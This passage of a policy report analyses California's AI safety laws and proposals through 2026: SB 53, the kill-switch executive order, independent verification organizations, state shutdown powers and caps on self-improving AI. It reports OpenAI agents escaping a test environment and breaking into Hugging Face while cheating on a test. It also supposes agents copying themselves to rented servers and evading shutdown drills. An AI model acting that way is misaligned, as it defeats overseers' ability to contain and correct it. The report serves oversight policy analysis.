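The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

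Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's protections. "Illusion" is too strong for excluded employees who report violations of SB 53, because California's general whistleblower law still protects them. It better describes the position of contractors hired to test a model, and of an engineer in another department who reports something dangerous but legal.

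Only the Attorney General can sue for the fines, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Under SB 1047, the developer of even the cheapest newly trained covered model could have been fined about $10 million for a first violation. SB 53 is stricter, though, about which violations can lead to a fine. A court can fine a company for failing to publish a required document or breaking its own framework even if nobody was in danger, while SB 1047 would have allowed fines on developers only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

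The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law, but the Attorney General would need another statute to punish it, perhaps the one against unfair business practices.

### What SB 53 left out

SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. A developer's framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and a company that chooses to include a shutdown plan must follow it. A 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that an earlier version of the bill mentioned shutdown, but only as something for developers to disclose.

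The law also does not require audits. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and state in each transparency report how much third parties were involved. It could apparently comply by reporting that none were.

SB 53 also does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A company has to explain how it reviews its risk assessments when it decides on a release, and it may not mislead the public about the danger. Releasing such a model would violate the law if the company had promised in its framework to hold it back, but the company does not have to make that promise. The Legislature wrote in the law's introductory findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but those findings do not create a duty like the reasonable care SB 1047 would have required.

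### The law's first year

The first known complaint came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the framework's "high risk" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have added the safeguards the framework required at that level, which were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research.

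OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the framework's central commitment, which is to assess each new model for four dangers (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give it a risk tier for each. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview in June and in full in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of these releases. By then, the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations during the year.

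OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had evaluated the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It had rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older policy includes no assessment for loss of control. SB 53 requires a company to summarize the assessments it makes under its published framework, so on Forlini's account the complaint looks strong. OpenAI may have made the missing assessments privately, but it should then have summarized them. If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

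Less is known about the reports companies file with the state. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the public can report incidents. The law keeps individual reports confidential. Cal OES must give the Legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year, starting in 2027.

The most important ruling so far on what developers must report concerned the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, said that the attack by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. By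 early September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation into the attack.

Outside researchers have so far examined how the state should apply the law more than whether companies obey it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Ziosi, Singer, Cuéllar and others (2026), called SB 53 a "critical first step". It recommended that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Several of the writers know the subject well from working on the 2025 report, but that work and Cuéllar's later move to Anthropic mean the assessment is not a detached one.

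### Whether transparency was the right first step

Supporters of SB 53 argue that the state should learn what companies are doing before it tells them what to do. Brookings summarized California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation, without halting the development of a valuable technology. The Midas Project's complaints give this argument some support. The group could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise because OpenAI had published it, and SB 53 made a fine possible where the accusation would once have brought only bad publicity.

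There was also a political argument for a modest law, since Wiener's realistic alternative after the veto may have been no law. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with Newsom to write a meaningful bill "that he would sign".

Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as quoted in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation, objected that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The first year largely bore this out, since the public complaints against OpenAI came from a nonprofit that compared published documents. Comparing documents can reveal that a company omitted a risk tier, but it cannot show whether an assessment was any good.

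ARI's objection is hard to rebut with the California Report, in which Bommasani and colleagues said that transparency needs independent verification. Legislators kept most of the disclosure requirements but removed the audits. They followed the advice to start with a narrow list of reportable incidents, but did not let Cal OES expand it. As a result, a law meant to produce evidence about dangerous AI did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, and the public learned about it from the companies involved.

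OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company changed its position in August 2026 and said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards".

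## What the September 2026 order does

On 10 August 2026, a Cal OES official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack had fallen below SB 53's reporting threshold. Less than six weeks later, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which gives GovOps three numbered instructions. In the first two, he set earlier deadlines for implementing SB 813 and AB 1405, the laws on outside checks he had signed nine days before. In the third, he asked GovOps for recommendations on changing state law and listed four ideas to study. One of these is the kill switch, which appears nowhere else in the order.

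The order put no new duty on any AI company and left frontier developers' existing legal obligations in California unchanged.

### What led to the order

The best-known incident happened in July. *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation* (Wright, 2026), a CNN article, reported that experimental OpenAI models had left a test environment without human direction and broken into Hugging Face's live systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

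Weeks later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. In a widely shared post on X, he accused AI companies of behaving irresponsibly even though, he said, they all believed AI threatened humanity's existence. Kuang reported that former colleagues quickly agreed with his warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a letter calling on AI developers to slow the pace at which they make their models more capable, according to Wright.

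A resignation and an open letter made it harder to dismiss the danger as something that worried only outsiders, though they add little direct evidence about how dangerous the models were. Newsom used them to show that insiders were worried too. In the order's preamble, he cited calls from people in the industry, "including company leaders", for slower development and stricter regulation.

He wrote that, besides the July break-in, there had been several apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, and that some agents had hacked other companies undetected for months. He named no company or case and did not mention SB 1047.

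Newsom's last reason was federal inaction. His office wrote in a press release on 18 September that the federal government had "done nothing" in response to the incidents. President Trump had signed an order on advanced AI in June, before the break-in. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* explains that the order invites developers to submit certain frontier models for government review up to 30 days before release. A draft had allowed up to 90 days, but Trump declined to sign it in late May after the industry pushed back.

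The federal review is voluntary, so it does not contradict the press release's more specific complaint that no federal law makes AI companies report dangerous incidents. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, did not suggest that such a law was coming either. In its opening, he credited American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

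### The deadlines

| What GovOps must do | Deadline in the order | Deadline in the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Write and publish the rules for becoming an IVO (SB 813) | 1 May 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Finish one set of tasks for the registry of AI auditors and begin another (AB 1405) | 1 December 2027 | Later than the order's date |
| Recommend changes to AI safety law | 16 November 2026 | None |

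Newsom could move the first deadline forward by eight months without changing SB 813, because the law tells GovOps to finish "on or before" 1 January 2028. The order does not state AB 1405's original deadline, but his office described the new date as an acceleration, so the statute must allow GovOps more time than he did.

Both of these deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The next governor could withdraw the order or set other dates, and GovOps would then have only the statutory deadlines to meet. A court is unlikely to hold the agency to the order's earlier deadlines, because the order ends with a clause, common in such documents, stating that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the state.

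The order also provides no money for the faster schedule, and SB 813 contains no appropriation. GovOps will have to find the staff and funds in its existing budget or a later one.

### SB 813 and the approval of outside experts

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, requires GovOps to decide which outside bodies California will recognize as competent to judge the risks of AI. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organization as a GovOps-designated AI auditor with "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". Companies, nonprofits and academic institutions can apply.

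GovOps has to write the application rules, the criteria for approval, and a procedure for suspending or removing an IVO. Applicants must state their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. GovOps must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it would assess. GovOps must also be ready to act against an IVO for false statements in an audit report, poor records, or lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because thieves could try to reach a laboratory's unreleased models through its outside testers.

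An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer can still switch to a more lenient IVO the following year, so an IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Accountants who audit large companies face the same pressure.

An IVO approved by GovOps must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than 12 months after approval. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes in its governance or funding that might affect its independence. The law does not require the report to include the results of individual assessments.

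SB 813 does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI model to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". SB 1047, by contrast, would have required every developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor every year.

SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if an agent damaged a hospital's records and the hospital sued, the developer could show the jury that an IVO had audited the agent to such a standard, but the jury could still find the developer careless. Nobody yet knows how much weight jurors would give such an audit, so it is hard to say how many developers will pay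 for one.

Legislators had considered giving the state a larger role in setting standards. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed a draft that would have created a commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The advanced standard would have covered areas including a model's reliability and security and the foreseeable risks of developing and deploying it.

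The final law has no commission. GovOps must look at existing standards and best practices and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. IVOs can start work sooner because they don't have to wait for the state to settle questions on which researchers disagree. But two IVOs might test the same model by different methods and reach opposite conclusions. The Senate approved the final version 37–0.

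The order requires GovOps to publish its criteria and application rules for IVOs by May 2027. Neither SB 813 nor the order sets a date for approving the first applicant, so California may have no IVOs by then even if GovOps meets the deadline.

### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, concerns auditors who check whether an AI system complies with state law. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran every test promised in its SB 53 framework without judging whether those tests could detect a serious danger. IVOs are meant to have expertise in the harder task of judging how dangerous a model is, although one organization could do both kinds of work.

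Under SB 813, an organization does not have to carry out compliance audits to register as an IVO. Trade reporting has sometimes blurred this point, as when CIO Dive described SB 813 as a law about how third parties assess models "for compliance with state law".

Under AB 1405, the state keeps a registry of AI auditors and holds them to standards of independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the 2025 draft already contained several rules on conflicts of interest, along with rules against misconduct by auditors enrolled with the state. The conflict-of-interest rules matter because a company can make a weak safety program look respectable by hiring an auditor with a stake in approving it.

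AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. Neither the governor's office nor CIO Dive mentioned any requirement that AI companies commission an audit. In his third instruction, Newsom asked GovOps to study mandatory audits of large frontier developers, which he probably wouldn't have done if the law already required them.

The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organization, backed both bills in a letter to Bauer-Kahan, calling them complementary parts of a "thoughtful and durable framework" for AI safety and accountability. The two laws fit together because SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor. But under Newsom's deadlines, GovOps must publish its criteria for IVOs seven months before it has to complete the first tasks for the auditor registry, so it may have to judge applicants before the registry is ready.

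### The four proposals

In the third instruction, Newsom asked GovOps to address the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of changes to state law on AI safety. The signed text lists four changes after the words "at least", so GovOps could have added others. It could also have reported that one of the four would not work.

The first idea was to require every large frontier developer to host an independent verification organization (IVO) on its premises for periodic audits and evaluations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, but they are government employees, whereas an IVO could be a private company working for the developer it inspects.

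An outsider on site could examine models that the company uses internally but has not released, whereas SB 53 gives the state only summaries of their risks. But people who work beside a company's engineers every day may come to share their views, and Newsom did not say whether the state or the developer would choose the IVO. He also did not say what the IVO could do about a danger it found. It might only be able to write a report, or it might have to warn Cal OES.

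**Checks on safety documents.** Newsom also asked about requiring independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that frontier developers must file. An IVO would decide whether the standards for this work were adequate. He did not specify whether the verifier would check that the documents were true or that the safety measures in them were good enough. For example, a company might truthfully report that it had tested a model for loss of control, even though the test was too easy to reveal anything.

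The opening summary of the governor's press release mentioned a proposal for third parties to "write safety plans for frontier AI companies", but the order contains no such proposal. The press release correctly described the idea further down as verification. Having third parties write the plans would be a much larger change, because a developer could then blame the outside writer for a bad plan, and the writer could not credibly verify its own work.

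The third proposal was to require a kill switch for frontier models and have an IVO verify "on an ongoing basis" that it worked. Newsom put the term "kill switch" in quotation marks and did not define it. He did not say who would operate the switch, what would trigger its use, or whether it would have to stop training runs as well as finished models, and he did not mention open-weight models.

SB 1047 would have resolved most of these questions, mainly by leaving the developer in charge of the switch and the conditions for using it. The bill's testing requirements were weaker, since its yearly auditor would not have had to run a shutdown drill.

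Regular tests could make a large difference, because a company might close its public chatbot within minutes but overlook agents running on a research cluster or agents that had copied themselves to rented machines. An IVO could start harmless test agents in several places, order a shutdown, and measure how long they all took to stop. A successful test would still leave some doubt, because a capable agent trying to avoid shutdown might behave differently from a harmless one.

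**Wider incident reporting.** The last proposal would expand SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". SB 53 already covers loss of control, but only when it causes death or bodily injury. Newsom wanted the new definition to cover the incidents that large frontier developers had recently reported, and his office gave the Hugging Face attack as an example.

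GovOps would need a definition that covered a break-in that injured nobody without covering every minor malfunction. An agent that deletes a test file without permission has also gone beyond its limits, and if companies had to report every such case, Cal OES might struggle to find the serious ones. The 2025 California Report warned against overly broad lists for this reason.

This proposal also left out one of the dangers in the preamble. A failed attempt to make a biological weapon with a chatbot would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. It would not be a loss-of-control incident either, since the model would have done what its user asked. GovOps was free to recommend reporting of such attempts, but Newsom did not ask it to.

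The first three proposals all depend on IVOs. If legislators made any of them compulsory before GovOps had approved enough IVOs, developers could not comply. The early SB 813 deadline may therefore be the most useful requirement in the order, even though it applies only to a state agency.

### Reports that Newsom had mandated a kill switch

Some news coverage made the order sound stronger than it was. Cirrone's report for Fox Business had a headline about a "kill switch" mandate, although its summary called the switch "proposed". CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* accurately reported that the order "does not require a shutoff yet".

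Newsom ordered agencies to develop safety recommendations, as Kuang correctly reported in her CalMatters article, but a summary above the article called them "safety regulations". Regulations are binding, and no statute allowed GovOps to impose a kill switch on AI companies.

Newsom's office helped make the order seem stronger than it is. It wrote in its headline that he would "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", but he did so only by asking for advice on whether and how to require one.

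### The advisers

Newsom gave GovOps 59 days for the recommendations and told it to consult national experts. Five days into that period, the Governor of California's office named four:

- Jason Goldman, the first Chief Digital Officer at the White House, who had earlier led product work at Google and Twitter and now sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity;
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and on the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI;
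- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford University professor who studies the governance of new technology and a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

None of the three academics who led Newsom's earlier study was on the list. Hadfield's earlier work is directly relevant to IVOs. In 2019 she and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. SB 813 has a similar licensing system but doesn't require companies to take part.

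The four know a great deal about government and law, but their official biographies do not show that any of them has built or tested a shutdown system for a large AI model. Newsom had asked whether such a kill switch was technically feasible. The governor's office wrote that the four would consult leading technical researchers, so the quality of their advice on that question would depend heavily on whom they consulted.

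### Reactions

The advisers praised the order, but all of them had just accepted a role in carrying it out, so their approval is weak evidence of its merits. Goldman said it addressed the hardest questions in AI safety governance, including "whether a model can be reliably shut down". Nelson said that the question was "not whether to govern AI, but how", and argued that verification, audits and mandatory transparency are durable enough to cope with rapid technical change. Reich hoped the work would speed up the science of testing, and said that people can benefit from AI only if they can trust it.

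Experts at UCLA also viewed the order favorably and thought it could effectively regulate new technologies, according to *Gavin Newsom’s executive order increases AI oversight, proposes ‘kill switch’* (2026), a report in the university's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin. Laws based on the recommendations could do that, but the order itself regulates only GovOps.

McNerney, the legislator behind SB 813, argued for outside oversight when Newsom signed the bill, saying that AI could improve people's lives but posed "significant risks" without effective guardrails. That argument supports compulsory checks better than voluntary ones, since careless developers are the least likely to volunteer. Three of Newsom's four proposals would have gone further than SB 813 by requiring developers to submit to independent verification.

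OpenAI had already accepted much of the case for stricter rules when it asked for a stronger SB 53 in August, as had Anthropic in Amodei's letter, but this did not commit either company to Newsom's specific proposals. A company can support wider incident reporting, which adds little burden, and still object to private inspectors in its laboratories. Industry associations including TechCA had opposed even the 2025 draft of AB 1405, which mainly regulated auditors, so compulsory audits are likely to meet stronger resistance.

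Trump's argument against burdensome regulation has little force against the deadlines, which cost developers nothing, but it has more against the on-site audits. The R Street Institute objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that the state should not regulate how companies develop models. That objection also applies more to the audits, because an IVO in a laboratory would be watching that development. Supporters of the audits can answer that the July break-in began inside a developer's own test.

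Oregon governor Tina Kotek soon followed Newsom. On 23 September, she told her state to assess whether it could require a kill switch for frontier models, according to Whole Community News' *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (2026). Kotek agreed with an argument that opponents of SB 1047 had made, that regulation would be "strongest and most effective at the federal level", but said that Trump kept dismissing even the most basic guardrails. If both states eventually require a kill switch and define it differently, developers will face the patchwork OpenAI warned about in 2024. They could probably build one system that meets the stricter definition, unless one state wants the developer to control the switch and the other wants control for itself.

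## What the state's experts recommended in November 2026

In recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November 2026, GovOps proposed requiring developers to build a shutdown system and show that it works, and letting the state order them to use it in an emergency. SB 1047 would have left that decision to the developer unless a judge intervened.

The recommendations are in an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. GovOps developed it in consultation with Cal OES and the four experts Newsom had named in September, according to the press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). An individual expert may therefore not agree with every proposal, although *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story reprinted by Lost Coast Outpost, credited the recommendations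 to the four experts.

### How a state-ordered shutdown would work

The procedure has five steps:

1. Before any emergency, the developer writes a risk containment protocol, a plan for stopping a dangerous model. It tests the protocol and obtains certification for it.
2. State officials find a credible reason to expect an imminent catastrophe or a major loss of control.
3. They conclude that the company cannot or will not deal with the danger itself.
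4. The state orders the company to shut the model down, and the order takes effect immediately.
5. A court reviews the order afterwards.

Suppose a developer's agents copy themselves onto rented servers and start probing an electricity company's control systems. The state would have no grounds for an order if the developer noticed and stopped every copy within an hour. But if the developer decided the agents were harmless and left them running, officials could order a shutdown that morning, and the developer would have to obey before it could argue its case.

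This power would be most useful against a company that refuses to act. A company might be unable to obey an order, for example, if its shutdown system did not reach the servers it rented. Testing and certification should make such failures rarer, but when one happened the state would need to give orders to the servers' owner. SB 1047 would have required operators of the largest computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer's models, and legislators could revive that rule. An order could not recall copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

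Officials would not need proof that a disaster was coming, so they could act in time. But they would sometimes be wrong, and they have little to guide them. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that AI companies' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalating risks, and "no clear thresholds" exist for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for corporate risk officers, raised the same problem and asked who would have the authority to act.

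GovOps left open which official would decide. The governor is accountable to voters but might be tempted to shut down a model, or spare one, for political reasons. The director of Cal OES would see the incident reports first, but answers to the governor. The Attorney General is elected separately, but the current one, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks the week Newsom released the report. OpenAI could reasonably object if its opponent in court could also turn off its models.

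A governor may already have some power to order a shutdown. The California Emergency Services Act allows a governor to proclaim a state of emergency when people or property face "extreme peril", and it lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause. The governor can then use the state's police power, its general authority to protect public safety, in the affected area. No court has decided whether this power includes turning off an AI model. Even if it does, the Act does not require developers to have a working shutdown system. The first step in the GovOps procedure would fill that gap.

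### State standards and licensed auditors

GovOps recommended that the state set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, drawing on national and international ones. California's law would then set a minimum for everyone the standards covered, whereas SB 53 holds companies only to safety commitments they choose themselves.

Anthropic's 2024 argument against prescribing precautions before anyone knows which ones work best still has some merit. If the state requires a particular test for dangerous behavior and researchers then find that models can recognize the test, companies may have to keep running it until officials update the standard. Legislators could reduce this problem by writing the goal, such as reliable shutdown, into statute and letting an agency revise the methods.

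IVOs would test models during training, development and deployment. These checks are voluntary under SB 813, but GovOps now wants them to be compulsory. It also wants the state to license IVOs and revoke the licenses of any that lose their independence or technical skill.

It also suggested that officials consider assigning evaluations to IVOs, so that developers would no longer choose who tested them. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

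*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, supports assigning auditors to companies. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who often falsely reported that emissions were within the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported far fewer false passes, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result does not show how much assignment would achieve on its own. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model.

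GovOps recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Protecting contractors will matter more if outside testing becomes mandatory, because more of the people who see a dangerous model will work for someone other than its developer. SB 1047, unlike SB 53, would have protected many of these people.

### Faster reports and smaller models

Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if the danger was imminent. The 48-hour deadline is much shorter than SB 53's 15 days, but the 24-hour deadline is similar to a rule already in that law. Anthropic worried in 2024 that even SB 1047's 72 hours was too short. Two days is long enough to report what happened but often too short to find out why, so a useful rule would accept a brief first notice and require a fuller account later.

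GovOps also recommended requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents. A short reporting deadline achieves little if most near misses don't count as reportable incidents.

GovOps moved toward the position Newsom took in his veto message by recommending a way to cover dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Legislators had already written in SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need further legislation.

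These models are hard to find because small developers not covered by the law have no duty to test for danger. The state could require tests only in fields where small models are known to be risky, such as biology. It would also have to revisit SB 53's definition of a foundation model, which may exclude DNA models.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

The least familiar proposal concerns AI systems that do AI research. Companies already use agents to write training code and run experiments. If people do less and less of this work, it could become recursive self-improvement (RSI). Developers and regulators might then have too little time to understand one model before the next arrives.

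GovOps recommended that developers report every quarter on their automated AI research, including the computing power they use for it. It also recommended giving the state a standby power to cap this research if it created a material risk of catastrophe. The report states, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, disagrees and wants legislators to impose the cap now, arguing that the technology moves faster than government and that the danger may become clear only when it is too late to act. That is a serious objection to any standby power. But the state does not yet have the figures it needs to choose a sensible limit, and the quarterly reports would supply them. If legislators delay the cap, they need to start the reports quickly, because a first report in 2028 would leave officials waiting a long time for data on a fast-changing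 practice.

Automated research will be hard to measure in any case. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, of which 10,000 run agents that design experiments, 40,000 run the experiments, and the rest serve customers. Automated research takes up 10 percent of the company's computing power if the state counts only the agents, or 50 percent if it also counts the experiments. Under a 20 percent cap, the company would not have to cut its research at all by the first definition, but would have to cut it by more than half by the second.

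### Where the press release went further than the report

GovOps's standards probably don't apply to every AI developer, although Newsom's office advertised "baseline standards for all AI developers". If they did, they would cover even a startup that adapts a small model to sort invoices, and GovOps would hardly have needed a separate way to bring in dangerous models below 10^26 operations.

The press release also listed the power to cap RSI among the new measures but did not mention that GovOps advised against using it yet. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research institute LawAI, described the measure more strongly, praising the report for including a ban on RSI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

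The governor's office left out of its short summary of the shutdown power the condition that the company must have failed to deal with the danger. Lost Coast Outpost's article included that condition, although its headline suggested that the power was aimed at new releases. The state could also use the power against a model that had been on sale for a year or one that the company had never released.

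### Compared with SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047 | November 2026 recommendations | Compared with SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's ability to shut a model down | Required | Required, with testing and certification | Further |
| State power to order a shutdown | Only through a court | Immediate order, court review afterwards | Further |
| Safety standards | Developer's own plan and reasonable care | Baseline set by the state | Further |
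| Outside checks | Yearly compliance audit | Testing by licensed IVOs from training to deployment | Further |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 48 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent | Further |
| Newly trained models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Also dangerous models below 10^26 operations | Further |
| AI that builds AI | A subject for the developer's tests | Quarterly reports and a standby cap | Further |
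| Whistleblowers who are contractors | Protected if they managed critical risks | Protected | Similar |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not in the governor's summary | Short |
| Customer checks by large cloud operators | Required | Not in the governor's summary | Short |

The missing ban on release may matter less than it seems, because legislators could write a similar rule into the baseline standards, such as requiring an IVO's approval before a company releases a model with dangerous abilities. The lack of rules for cloud operators matters more, because those companies may be the only ones able to stop a model that has escaped its developer.

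### Reactions

Most published reactions were favorable, but Newsom's office chose many of them for a press release, *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026). Several came from people whose organizations work on the kind of oversight GovOps proposed. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, commended the report. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, which campaigned for SB 813, called it a "detailed roadmap" for independent oversight. Bullock praised the shutdown section for its detailed guidance on emergency powers. His praise deserves more weight because those powers are a legal question.

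Rob Reich, one of the four advisers, said that the cafeteria at a frontier AI company gets more oversight than the models the company designs. His comparison is fair for inspection, because health officials can enter a kitchen to inspect it, but no California official has a similar right to test an unreleased model. Developers do, however, have disclosure duties under SB 53.

Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who had co-led the 2025 study behind SB 53, was encouraged that the report advanced discussion of issues such as independent evaluation of models. His response did not commit Anthropic to state-ordered shutdowns or a cap on its research.

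OpenAI had asked in August for a stronger SB 53, which fits the proposal for wider incident reporting, but that was before GovOps suggested that the state could turn off the company's models. Bonta is also suing OpenAI, which gives it another reason to be cautious about new powers for state officials.

Industry groups have objected to much milder rules. Three of them wanted a 60-day grace period in SB 53, which is hard to reconcile with a shutdown order that takes effect immediately. The R Street Institute objected to regulating model development, and that objection applies even more directly to a cap on research. Supporters can answer that the research itself may be dangerous before a company has a product to sell.

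### The bills of 7 December

Senators introduced AI safety bills on 7 December 2026, the day the new Legislature met. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that would set safety standards, strengthen human oversight, ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reported that two Bay Area senators were behind the effort to slow recursive self-improvement and that Bonta supported it.

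Senator Josh Becker announced a "pacing" bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in October, before GovOps finished its report. On his website, he calls it the first of its kind. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving AI companies could devote to recursive self-improvement, and Cal OES would adjust the limits every quarter. The companies would also have to produce monthly safety reports and have them independently verified.

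Becker and Bonta want to go further than GovOps, which recommended quarterly reports and only a standby cap. Limiting the share of a company's computing power used for RSI would not hold its research at a fixed speed, although CBS News reported that the bill would enact "speed limits". If the limit were 20 percent, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 for RSI. Once it had 200,000 chips, it could use 40,000, unless Cal OES lowered the limit. Legislators will also need a way to decide which five companies are moving fastest and a rule for companies that enter or leave the group halfway through the year.

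Wolffe reported that Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed a bill to establish safety standards and make safety evaluations mandatory. This bill is closer to the GovOps report's main recommendations. If legislators move quickly, it would make SB 813's voluntary system compulsory less than a year after that system takes effect.

### Newsom, Becerra and the calendar

Newsom is unlikely to sign any of these bills. His term ends on 4 January 2027, three days before committees can normally hear a bill introduced on 7 December. A special session would avoid that wait. According to Focal News, he told the Sacramento Press Club in late November that he would love to call one, but said, "I need a partner." He can summon lawmakers without their leaders' permission, but lawmakers can meet and pass nothing, and the leaders had not publicly committed themselves.

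Under the executive order Newsom planned for the week of 7 December, agencies could prepare by drafting job descriptions, studying existing standards and planning a system for incident reports. He denied that he was trying to influence the next administration and said he was doing his job leading his own. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra can change or withdraw the order.

Becerra's support for the proposals is recent. In September, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to the safety guidelines Newsom had just set out, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). After winning the election, Becerra said companies should earn trust through "verification, not pinky promises" and promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority.

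That list did not include a cap on RSI. Becerra may later support one, but for now his promise fits McNerney's bill better than Becker's. During his campaign, he supported funding for CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

### Federal efforts to override state law

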